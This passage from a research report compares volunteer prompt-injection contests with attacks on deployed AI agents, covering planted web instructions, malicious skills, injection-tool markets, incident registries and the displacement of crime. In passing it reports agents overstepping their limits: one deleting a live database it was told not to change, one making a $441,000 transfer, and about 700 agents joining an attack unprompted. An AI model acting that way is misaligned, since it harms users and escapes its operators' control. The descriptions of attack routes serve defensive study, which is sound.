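Herr and colleagues count any two parties who report the same flaw, including Google's own automated testing system. Ablon and Bogart compare a secretive group with the public, and suggest that the overlap is low because private finders look for different flaws and use different techniques. This is closer to comparing criminals with volunteers, but it covers only one private group. That group's collection is small and may be unusual, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

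Records of duplicate reports miss later rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a flaw once a company has released a fix. A flaw that is fixed quickly therefore looks harder to find than it is. Vendors took an average of 81 days to fix flaws in Chromium's stable versions and 12 days in its development versions, which may partly explain why hunters rediscovered twice as many flaws in the stable versions. More outside hunters also reported flaws in the stable versions (1,297, compared with 198).

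Severity probably contributes to the gap between the two browser studies. Atefi and colleagues include minor flaws, and found that hunters rediscovered Firefox's high and critical flaws more often than the rest, perhaps partly because larger rewards attract more hunters. But at Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, the rediscovery rate was lower for the most severe flaws (16.9%) than for the next level down (28.1%).

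Even within one data set, the annual disclosure rate depends on how it is calculated. For 127 exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimate an average life of 6.9 years before disclosure, using a model in which the risk of disclosure stays constant. That implies outsiders disclose 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, of the surviving flaws each year, more than twice the published rate of 5.76%. The published rate is a median across years, and the stock used to calculate it includes exploits whose status the researchers did not know. The flaws known to the secretive group may therefore have overlapped with public discoveries more than the published rate suggests.

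Some flaws are also much easier to find than others. Atefi and colleagues found that rediscoveries of a flaw cluster in the days after it is first reported, then continue at a low rate. They infer that a limited number of flaws can be found quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

The volunteers in a contest can be a good stand-in for ordinary thieves but a poor one for specialists. Suppose that half of a system's weaknesses are easy to find and half are hard, and that volunteers and ordinary thieves, working independently, each find 80% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. The volunteers find only 42.5% of all the weaknesses, but they find 76% of those that the thieves find, because both groups find mostly easy ones. If a specialist team uses only hard weaknesses, the volunteers find just 5% of the weaknesses it uses.

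### Bug hunters and attackers

Duplicate reports mostly measure overlap among friendly hunters. Even among friendly groups, outside hunters and the browser makers' own teams reported significantly different mixes of flaws. Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounty programmes complement the expertise of internal staff. Outside hunters can therefore improve a company's coverage even if they are no more skilled than its own testers.

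Atefi and colleagues also compared outside hunters' reports with flaws that attackers had exploited. They could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so the percentages for those flaws are rough. All of the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable versions, compared with 78.9% of the hunters' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of the hunters' reports.

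We would expect both differences if attackers and hunters had similar abilities but made different choices. A hunter can earn a reward for a flaw that does no serious damage, or for one in a version that only testers run, but an attacker gains little from either.

The kinds of programming error that attackers exploited and outside hunters reported were more alike. Attackers most often exploited memory buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory. These were also the errors that hunters reported most often in Firefox and second most often in Chromium. The match was weaker for the affected components. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited XPConnect, a component in which hunters reported relatively few flaws.

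This comparison doesn't measure coverage, because hunters and attackers can find the same kind of error without finding the same errors. It also understates the relevance of hunters' work, because a flaw that a company repairs promptly may never appear among the exploited ones, even if an attacker would soon have found it.

A leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency gives a rare view of an attacker's stock. Herr and colleagues report that someone else had already discovered and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, and that a fix existed for it. They warn against treating this 20% as a general rate, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

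### From software flaws to agents

These studies cover conventional software, so their rediscovery rates may not apply to AI agents. Researchers can often tell that two reports describe the same software flaw because the same fix removes it. Attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, and a developer may have no single fix that blocks a given attack. Two people might both pretend that a request comes from the user's employer but use different words. Researchers could count these as two attacks because the wording differs, or as one because the pretence is the same. A rediscovery rate for agents could therefore be close to zero or very high, depending on how finely researchers divide the attacks.

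Attacks on agents are also quicker to try. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, whereas a contestant can test a new wording within minutes. With so many attempts, volunteers and thieves will probably both find the easiest attacks, which raises coverage. Each group will also find many attacks that the other doesn't.

A contest among volunteers can show how hard an agent is to hijack even if it predicts none of the attacks that thieves will use. If an agent has hundreds of usable weaknesses, volunteers and thieves might each find 20 and have none in common, yet both would rightly conclude that the agent is easy to hijack. Low overlap becomes a problem when the developer trains the model on the volunteers' attacks, because that training may not protect against techniques that only the thieves found.

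Contestants' backgrounds matter less when attacks can be written in ordinary language. Many criminals can write a persuasive message, though few have the training to find a new browser flaw. Contestants could differ from offenders in age, education and occupation and still find much the same easy attacks.

Some attacks nevertheless seem hard to think of. Most of the Arena's families of reusable attacks came from a single contestant each. The organisers grouped attacks into families by similar wording, so other contestants may have had the same ideas and expressed them differently. But if the ideas were that rare, a group of thieves might have one that no contestant had, and an agent that withstood the contest could fail against it.

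## Attacks seen on deployed agents

If red-team contests are a good guide to real crime, attacks on deployed agents should resemble contest attacks in their aims, their routes and the skill they require. During 2026, security companies and academics looked for such attacks on public web pages, in software marketplaces and on criminal forums. They found thousands of planted instructions but very few victims, and most of the instructions were for actions that would not benefit a thief.

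### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google published a scan for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google's staff first collected pages containing well-known injection phrases. Most matches came from research papers and security articles that discuss such phrases, so the staff had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged to the page's subject or seemed out of place, and then checked the results by hand.

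Most of the instructions Google found were a nuisance at worst. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, or tried to keep AI away, in one case by luring it to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages carried instructions to steal data or delete files on the user's machine. Google thought most of their authors were experimenting or playing pranks, and it saw little use of the stronger techniques researchers had published in 2025.

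Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The category is small and Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects further growth because attackers weigh costs against benefits. In the terms of the offender's rule, more capable agents are worth more to an attacker (V rises) and carry out malicious instructions more reliably (p rises), while automation lowers the cost of an attack (c falls).

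In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the kind of counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. People who supplied content, such as job advertisements, to someone else's platform placed 18%, and commenters placed 2%.

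An injection on a site owner's own page isn't necessarily benign, because the owner can be a criminal. The wording is better evidence of intent. After adding pages from two other search services, the researchers had 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The ten templates found on the most pages made up about 73%. Their instructions to AI systems were to produce things like random numbers, a story or an error message, to cite the page, or to leave its content alone. None was a request for money or private data.

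Prompt injections on web pages seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, but the rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. These figures resemble the success rates in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but the contest's rates include participants' failed drafts, so a finished contest attack is probably much stronger than a typical injection on the web.

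### Pages that ask for money

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One is meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and another to direct it to a donation link. A third is meant to obtain a secret access key, and a fourth to delete files. The other six are meant to redirect an agent, promote a site or its author, or spoil the agent's answer.

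Sewani presents all ten as attacks, but at least four could be jokes or puzzles. The text that asks for the key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Another asks for a poem about corn, a third asks for the word "cows" in summaries, and a fourth is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani does not report that any agent obeyed. Forcepoint sells software that blocks these pages, so it has an interest in treating them as serious.

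Several sites shared the same wording, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tools. Copying is a simpler explanation, since anyone who wants to tease an AI can take the wording from an article about prompt injection.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the cloud security company Zscaler, provides clearer evidence of crime. Zscaler's researchers found a website with fake documentation for a programming library. The attacker had filled it with search terms so that coding agents looking for the library would find it, and hidden text told the agents to buy a $3 licence by card or cryptocurrency. The same attacker had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. A separate website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell AI systems to treat it as DeBank's official address.

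The $3 request looks more like a working fraud than the $5,000 demand. An owner might let an agent spend $3 without approval, and the attacker can take the same small sum from many victims, which fits the economics of mass attack. Human visitors also saw the payment options, so the attacker could earn money without hijacking an agent.

Zscaler's researchers tested the payment page on their own agent, which had no spending limit and used no real money. Of the 26 models they tested, 4 paid. On the fake DeBank site, two models accepted the address as genuine, each in only one of the test conditions. None did when the researchers also supplied the real site.

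Nobody has shown that an agent outside the test paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that earlier frauds used the same wallet. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, nevertheless states that the two campaigns caused financial losses, so a count based on such entries would include an unconfirmed theft.

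### Malicious add-ons

Attackers can also publish malicious skills for users to install. A skill is a small package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a new task. The security software company ESET (2026) describes an analysis of 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May. It rated 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious.

The number of malicious skills ESET found rose from about 600 to over 3,000, while the total it examined rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Part of the fall may be due to ESET scanning different repositories as it expanded.

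ESET's definition of "malicious" also covers more than attacks on the person who installs a skill. ESET blocked a video tool that needed the user's access key because its developers could later change the tool to send the key to themselves. Other blocked skills help their users break into company networks. The number of skills designed to steal from their own users must therefore be lower than 3,000.

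A smaller survey, *Technical Report* (2026), found a higher share, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or about 1.9 per 100. The payloads stole login details, installed backdoors or copied data. At least eight malicious skills were still available on the marketplace ClawHub when the report was published.

Malicious add-ons seem to work better than planted text. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and tested five current models on them. The models did harm in 49% to 73% of runs when the cause was a malicious or altered tool or package, and in 0% to 28% when it was an injected instruction. An attacker who knew this would have good reason to publish a malicious skill instead of planting text in an email, but the Arena did not let contestants publish skills.

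### The market for injection tools

In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI agents. Proofpoint's examples include instructions to send out spreadsheets, upload financial data or steal passwords. The calendar tool requires little action from the victim, because an invitation can appear in a calendar, and an assistant may read it, before the user accepts it.

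These products resemble contest attacks more closely than most text on web pages does. They hide instructions in ordinary documents and target data that a thief could use. But the advertisements don't show that anyone has bought the products. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one sample PDF as its author intended.

The price would deter few serious thieves. In the earlier invoice example, one $1,000 theft would pay for more than six months of the cheapest subscription. A thief collecting $3 licence fees would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription, so the tools are better suited to thieves who attack businesses.

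Proofpoint says that criminals have turned to attacking AI systems less than many security managers expected, and suggests that they lack an incentive to change while deceiving people still works so well. This assessment is more credible because Proofpoint has a reason to stress the danger, since SecurityBrief UK reports that it sells protection for workplaces where people and agents work together.

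Criminals also trade access to AI services. Sophos' *AI in the Underground* describes forum posts that offer access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and other users quickly showed interest. A thief who finds such a key in an agent's files can probably sell it, even if the agent has no money.

### Incidents with real victims

In the public record, researchers' demonstrations often look like crimes. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. A paper called this a "real-world" exploit, but nobody documented harm to a customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records from 2022 to early September 2026. It marks harm as real only if somebody suffered a consequence, so it lists the Copilot exploit as a demonstration.

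The table gives their counts for the whole registry and for the 336 cases in which an agent built on generative AI took the action.

| Kind of record | All records | Real harm | Generative agent acted | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and attempts outside tests | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Weaknesses reported to or by vendors | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
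| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

Researchers occasionally cause harm. In a 2026 demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

Wang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast among 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests, 62 of which involved no attacker.

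The two collections differ on how common attacks are. Among generative agents that acted, Kumar and colleagues count 44 harmful attacks and 34 harmful accidents, while Wang and colleagues count 10 attacks and 62 accidents. Different inclusion rules explain at least part of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted an incident only if the harm came from an action the agent chose, excluded agents with malicious owners, and put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Kumar and colleagues include misuse and cover a longer period. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

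*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts the extensive academic literature on attacks with the relatively few documented incidents. The security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims.

In some of the clearest crimes, the attackers didn't need to manipulate an agent. Sophos (2026) describes intruders who used access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot from Salesloft, to get into the Salesforce accounts where businesses using Drift kept their customer records. A token lets one program use another without a password, so somebody who steals it can take the data directly, however well the chatbot resists planted text.

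Attackers can also use an agent to extend a break-in that began with deceiving a person. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) relays Google's November 2026 account of intrusions at cryptocurrency firms. The attackers posed as recruiters. Once they had access, they altered the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used them to download a backdoor. Their motive was presumably money. A contest that measured how well Claude Code ignores planted text would not have tested this attack, because the attackers could already change the agent's configuration.

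Kumar and colleagues list another case from 2026, revealed by a vulnerability disclosure, in which an attacker used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. This gave the attacker access to a channel that users trust, which could be worth far more than anything stored on a single machine.

Some attackers target AI systems that screen for scams or malware. Proofpoint cites a case found by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a scam page contained hidden text meant to make an automated reviewer approve its advertising. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, mentions malware containing an instruction to AI systems that analyse malware, apparently so that they would classify it as harmless. In both cases, the attacker wanted the system to make a wrong decision and expected to profit later from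 the people it should have protected. Both were attempts, so they are better evidence of what attackers want than of which attacks work.

A legitimate company can also plant instructions. In December 2026, a developer wrote on a Chinese forum that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had answered ordinary requests with instructions to the AI agent running it. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained a request for the user's login name and internet address, the agent's task and its operating instructions. The company said it was trying to identify automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied none of this information, and no other loss is known. Few outsiders could use this route, because the text came from a service the agent had good reason to trust.

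Many of the largest known losses were accidents. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database when it was supposed to change nothing. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, which they class as a mistake without an attacker. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face while working on evaluation tasks, although nobody had told them to. Accidents don't contradict the forecast claim, which is only about attacks, but a contest's success rate excludes them and so doesn't measure the overall risk of using an agent.

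Evidence from incidents goes out of date as quickly as contest results do. Wang and colleagues tested five current models, and none repeated the $441,000 transfer or a second transfer, which xAI's chatbot Grok had relayed. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, repeated both.

### How the observed attacks compare with contests

| | Contest attacks | Attacks on deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Set by the organisers, often a leak or forbidden action that the agent must also conceal | On web pages, mostly pranks, promotion and keeping AI away; in clearer crimes, small payments, login details and access |
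| Route | In the Arena, text in a fixed place that the agent will read | Attackers' own web pages, malicious skills, stolen tokens and altered settings; hidden text in emails and invitations is on sale |
| Skill | Attacks refined against the agent's responses | Mostly copied wording on web pages; more skill in the intrusions, though often in deceiving people |
| Persistence | About 4,800 attempts each by the Arena's 50 busiest contestants | The same text copied across many pages; several stages in the intrusions |

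Volunteer red teams are poor predictors of attackers' aims. Most people who plant instructions on web pages want to get a laugh, attract more visitors or be left alone, and competition organisers have little reason to offer prizes for any of these. The aims match better if we consider only clear crimes, because thieves and contestants both try to obtain private data and trigger payments.

Contests also put too much weight on planted text. Attackers do try it, as the $3 licence shows, and the tools on sale suggest that email attacks may follow. But the Drift intruders used a stolen token, and the intruders at the cryptocurrency firms started by deceiving people. A firm that planned its defences around contest results might spend heavily on making its agent ignore instructions from strangers while leaving the agent's credentials poorly protected.

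The web scans support one prediction of the work-averse model, that attackers will reuse a few methods. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, each a separate site or server, and 54 templates produced nearly all the injections. However, the model assumes that attackers want money, and most of the people who wrote these injections apparently didn't, so the reuse may only show that copying is easy.

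The record cannot show whether contests predict the rate of attacks. Kumar and colleagues point out that public reports do not reveal how many agents are in use or how often they run. Without those numbers, 44 harmful attacks could mean that attacks are rare or that few agents were in use until recently.

### Why the record is skewed

The attacks found on web pages look crude partly because of how researchers searched for them. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all looked for familiar phrases, a method that can miss attacks with new wording. A search for phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions could miss the Arena's most reusable attacks, which posed as the controls of a simulation.

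The scans also covered the places where attackers have least to gain. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, private email and company documents. An attacker who wants one firm's payments agent to read an invoice will send it to the firm rather than post it on the web. Google's finding of low sophistication is therefore weak evidence about targeted attacks, though it is good evidence about the open web.

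Searching for phrases can also flag text that isn't an attack. Unit 42's article about injections on the web begins with an instruction for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not follow the commands it quotes. A careless scan could count that warning as an attack. News reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster itself investigated and blamed human error. They corrected 76 of the 253 records they collected, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong.

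The record also depends on who publishes. One independent researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 cases (22%) in which a generative agent acted. Kumar and colleagues add that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible, and that people seldom report successful defences. A victim may not want to admit that a stranger controlled its agent. The public knows about Alibaba Cloud's prompts because a customer investigated, and the company has not said whether any agent sent it data.

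The most serious distortion in the public record is that it underrepresents skilled attacks, which are harder to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents suffer 900 crude attacks and 100 skilled ones. Victims notice half of the crude attacks and 5% of the skilled ones, and they report a fifth of what they notice. The public record would then contain 90 crude attacks and one skilled attack, so skilled attacks would make up about 1% of the record but 10% of all attacks.

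Accidents are much easier to notice than prompt injections. People find out quickly when an agent deletes their database, and they often complain in public, but they may never learn that an assistant is quietly forwarding their login codes. The counts of 62 accidents and two prompt injections therefore probably understate the share of harm that injections cause, by an unknown amount. Attacks that hide the harm from the user, as most Arena tasks required, are the least likely to appear in any public record, even if criminals succeed with them.

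## Where attackers go when one target is hardened

Developers can train their models against the attacks that contestants find. A thief who can then no longer hijack one firm's agent might give up, try another firm's agent or steal in some other way. If most thieves switch to another agent or method, protecting one agent prevents less crime than one would expect from the fall in its attack success rate.

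### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement is a shift of crime to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender after someone blocks one opportunity. The table shows what might happen if a developer trained the payments agent in the earlier example to ignore instructions hidden in invoices.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | The thief sends the same invoice to firms in another country, whose payments agents lack the protection |
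| Time | The thief sends invoices at the weekend, when nobody checks what the agent pays |
| Target | The thief attacks the firm's coding agent instead |
| Method | The thief steals the payments agent's access token instead of planting text |
| Offence | The thief gives up diverting payments and sells stolen customer records |
| Offender | The thief stops, and somebody else takes over the fraud |

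The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* treats a change of offender as replacement rather than displacement, because the original offender has stopped instead of adapting. It calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, and malign when it does more. A thief who switches from $10,000 invoices to a few $3 licence fees does less harm, but one who switches from attacking an agent that buys office supplies to attacking one that orders a hospital's drugs could do much more.

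Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, is a fall in crime beyond the protected targets. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* attributes it to deterrence, when offenders are unsure how far the added risk extends, and to discouragement, when they decide the rewards no longer justify the effort. Suppose one software company's payments agents start reporting suspicious invoices to the police. Thieves who cannot tell which company's agent a firm uses may stop sending such invoices to anyone.

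### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that had made particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. These are shares of checks, so they don't mean that 26% of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. The table covers 572 of the checks.

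| Form | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The totals for displacement and diffusion are nearly equal largely because of the checks for changes of place, which make up almost half of the table. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 84 times (28%) and diffusion 52 times (17%). An attacker who gives up on one agent can easily change target or method, so these less favourable figures are probably a better guide to attacks on agents. They may still be too high, because evaluators may have looked for such changes mainly where they suspected them.

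According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident finding, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without supplying data. The reviewers recorded any result "consistent with" either effect. Most of the evaluations did not allow a comparison of the crime displaced with the crime prevented. In the 13 that did, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

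Later reviews are more rigorous but narrower. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found 44 suitable studies of policing focused on particular areas and combined the results of 16. Crime fell in the targeted areas, any increases nearby were not statistically significant, and diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement. *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, a meta-analysis of 59 tests, also found that reductions in crime spilled over into surrounding areas. Both reviews are good evidence that crime doesn't simply move nearby, but they provide little evidence about offenders who change their methods.

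Bowers and colleagues also used the weighted displacement quotient, which two of them had developed earlier. If A is the number of crimes in the protected area, B the number in a neighbouring area and C the number in a comparison area, with 0 for before the project and 1 for after, the quotient is

(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 120 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 110 next door and stay at 400 in the comparison area. The quotient is −0.125, so displacement cancelled an eighth of the gain. When a project has reduced crime, a positive quotient indicates diffusion, and a quotient below −1 means displacement outweighed the gain.

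The quotient doesn't count crime that moves further away. If another 30 burglaries had shifted to a distant town, displacement would have cancelled half the gain, and the quotient would still be −0.125. Offenders may also turn to crimes that are rarely reported or hard to detect, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud as an example. Studies of burglary and street crime may therefore have missed some of the displacement most relevant here.

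Still, displacement is likely to be partial, because offenders know a limited number of places and methods, and even highly motivated offenders need time to learn others. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no evidence of a shift to bank robbery. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, again with no evidence that offenders had switched to other likely crimes.

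### Whether distance matters online

Criminologists explain much of this with "familiarity decay", the idea that displacement becomes less likely the further offenders would have to go from places they know. A burglar in a strange town doesn't know the escape routes, but someone who emails instructions to an agent doesn't need one and can reach an agent in another country as easily as a nearby one.

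Familiarity with methods still matters online. Someone who can write a persuasive email may not know how to steal an access token, so they can switch easily between agents that read email but less easily to another kind of attack. Online attackers can also test whether a target is protected, often at little risk, so diffusion that depends on their uncertainty may fade sooner than it would with street crime. Two well-documented cases show how much offenders shifted their attacks when distance was no obstacle.

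### Card fraud after chip cards

A payment card's chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes the card very hard to copy, but it does not stop someone from using a stolen card number online. The Atlanta Fed (2019) found that chips in the United Kingdom, France and Australia were highly successful against counterfeit cards in shops, but that total fraud did not fall dramatically.

The United States adopted chips later. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that the chip's share of in-person card spending rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Over the same period, in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud, mostly online or by telephone, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased by $0.40 billion. Fraudulent use of account numbers led the growth in the other types of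 fraud.

Thieves moving from shops to online fraud can't easily explain all of the increase, even though these figures look like a clear case of displacement. If those thieves stole as much online as they had in person, they would account for at most $0.77 billion of the $1.17 billion rise. People were also buying more online, which gave thieves more to steal whether or not they had ever copied a card.

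*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) accounts for that growth by dividing remote fraud by remote spending. On debit cards in the largest networks, including Visa and Mastercard, remote fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips were common. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years, whereas many other countries had seen a surge after they introduced chips. The American figures cover only debit cards, but they suggest that much of the increase in remote fraud would have happened without chips.

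One likely reason is that American thieves could still commit fraud in person. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that counterfeit fraud on the same networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then returned to 9.1 cents in 2021. Cards still had a magnetic stripe, which thieves could copy and terminals could read when a chip failed. Fraud with lost or stolen cards rose from 1.6 to 4.5 cents on networks that did not require a PIN. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

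Australia and France have since reduced remote fraud as well, using measures such as stronger checks on the customer's identity. Reversing the initial surge in those countries took a second set of defences.

### Attack-for-hire services after police takedowns

Police have repeatedly acted against booter services, which sell floods of internet traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of seizures. In December 2022, police took over the web addresses of 48 services, about half of those then operating. Of these, 23 never returned. The other 25 did, typically within a day, but attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before.

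After the seizures, the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. Two large services that survived stayed about the same size, so the recovery came mainly from smaller services setting up. In May 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks did not change significantly.

Even the six-week fall may not be entirely due to the police. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four data sets showed a significant fall at the same time a year earlier. But all four showed one in the winter of the seizures, so the operation probably had some effect.

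Customers had little trouble finding alternatives. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one, so some customers evidently already knew several services. Customers of the seized sites could also switch to a supplier that the police had missed. Akamai describes a later operation against networks of hijacked devices that became a major threat in 2025 and 2026. In that operation, the authorities again had to shut down attack-for-hire services.

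Some operators never returned. Two of them advertised their code for sale or looked for freelance work, and others left quietly. Vu and colleagues also describe an advertising campaign in 2017 and 2018 that warned British internet users that such attacks were illegal. It cost a few thousand pounds and coincided with six months of flat demand for attacks on British targets, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

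The seizures removed suppliers without making any victim harder to attack, so they are a poor analogy for training an agent to resist attacks. They are a better guide to what might happen if police shut down the sellers of prompt injection tools. Customers would probably find new sellers within weeks, unless very few people could make tools that worked.

### Attacks that carry over between models

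An attacker can move from one agent to another with little work if the same text hijacks both. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked 1% to 5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on every other model. The researchers suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit weaknesses common to many models, and that simpler attacks also work on weak models.

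The 44–81% range is less certain than it looks, partly because it rests on only 44 attacks, each of which counts for more than two percentage points. The attacks also came only from tasks on which somebody had broken Opus 4.5, and those tasks may have been easier to attack on every model. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would also make attacks carry over more often. These limitations cast little doubt on the direction of the result, because the same pattern appeared across most of the models.

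An attack that beats a strong model can therefore remain useful after that model's developer has blocked it. The attacker can use it against agents built on other models and expect it to work about half the time or better, unless those models' developers have blocked it too. Organisers who share a successful attack with only one developer may protect that developer's customers but leave other developers' customers exposed. The Arena's organisers gave each lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes.

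### Whether hardening one agent endangers others

The argument for expecting displacement is that thieves blocked by one agent still want money, other agents are weaker, and the same attacks work on them. If those agents also become too hard to attack, thieves can steal passwords or deceive staff. Each step is plausible but holds for only some attackers.

Hardening an agent can push attackers toward other targets only if it stops them. Someone whose attacks work on Qwen3 VL but never on Opus 4.5 was already no threat to an agent built on Opus 4.5, so making that agent more resistant gives them no reason to change. Attackers also won't leave if they can still get in by another route, as card thieves could with the magnetic stripe. An agent that ignores hidden text in invoices but accepts a malicious skill may be attacked just as often as before.

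Blocked attackers will move to a new target only if they also want to continue. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals and people who steal for money to look for new opportunities more often than opportunists do. Pranksters will probably find something else to do. The six-week recovery in attack-for-hire suggests that demand for an illegal service can outlast many of its suppliers, although some of the recovery came from new customers or new services rather than the people the police had disrupted.

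How attackers move from a strong agent to a weaker one depends on their methods. A thief who researches firms individually and fails at one can spend the next hour on another. Outsiders often can't see which model a firm uses, so the thief may have to try several firms. Each attempt takes some effort, but less than inventing a new attack would.

Text planted on a web page already reaches the weaker agents, so mass attackers don't need to look for them. When one developer blocks the text, the other agents receive no more attacks than before, and they may receive fewer, because protected users can make an attack unprofitable, as in Florêncio and Herley's model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudulent page costs $200 to set up, 1,000 agents read it, and 10% of them lose $3 each. The attacker takes in $300, for a profit of $100. If developers protect half of the agents completely, the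 attacker takes in only $150 and would lose money by setting up another page.

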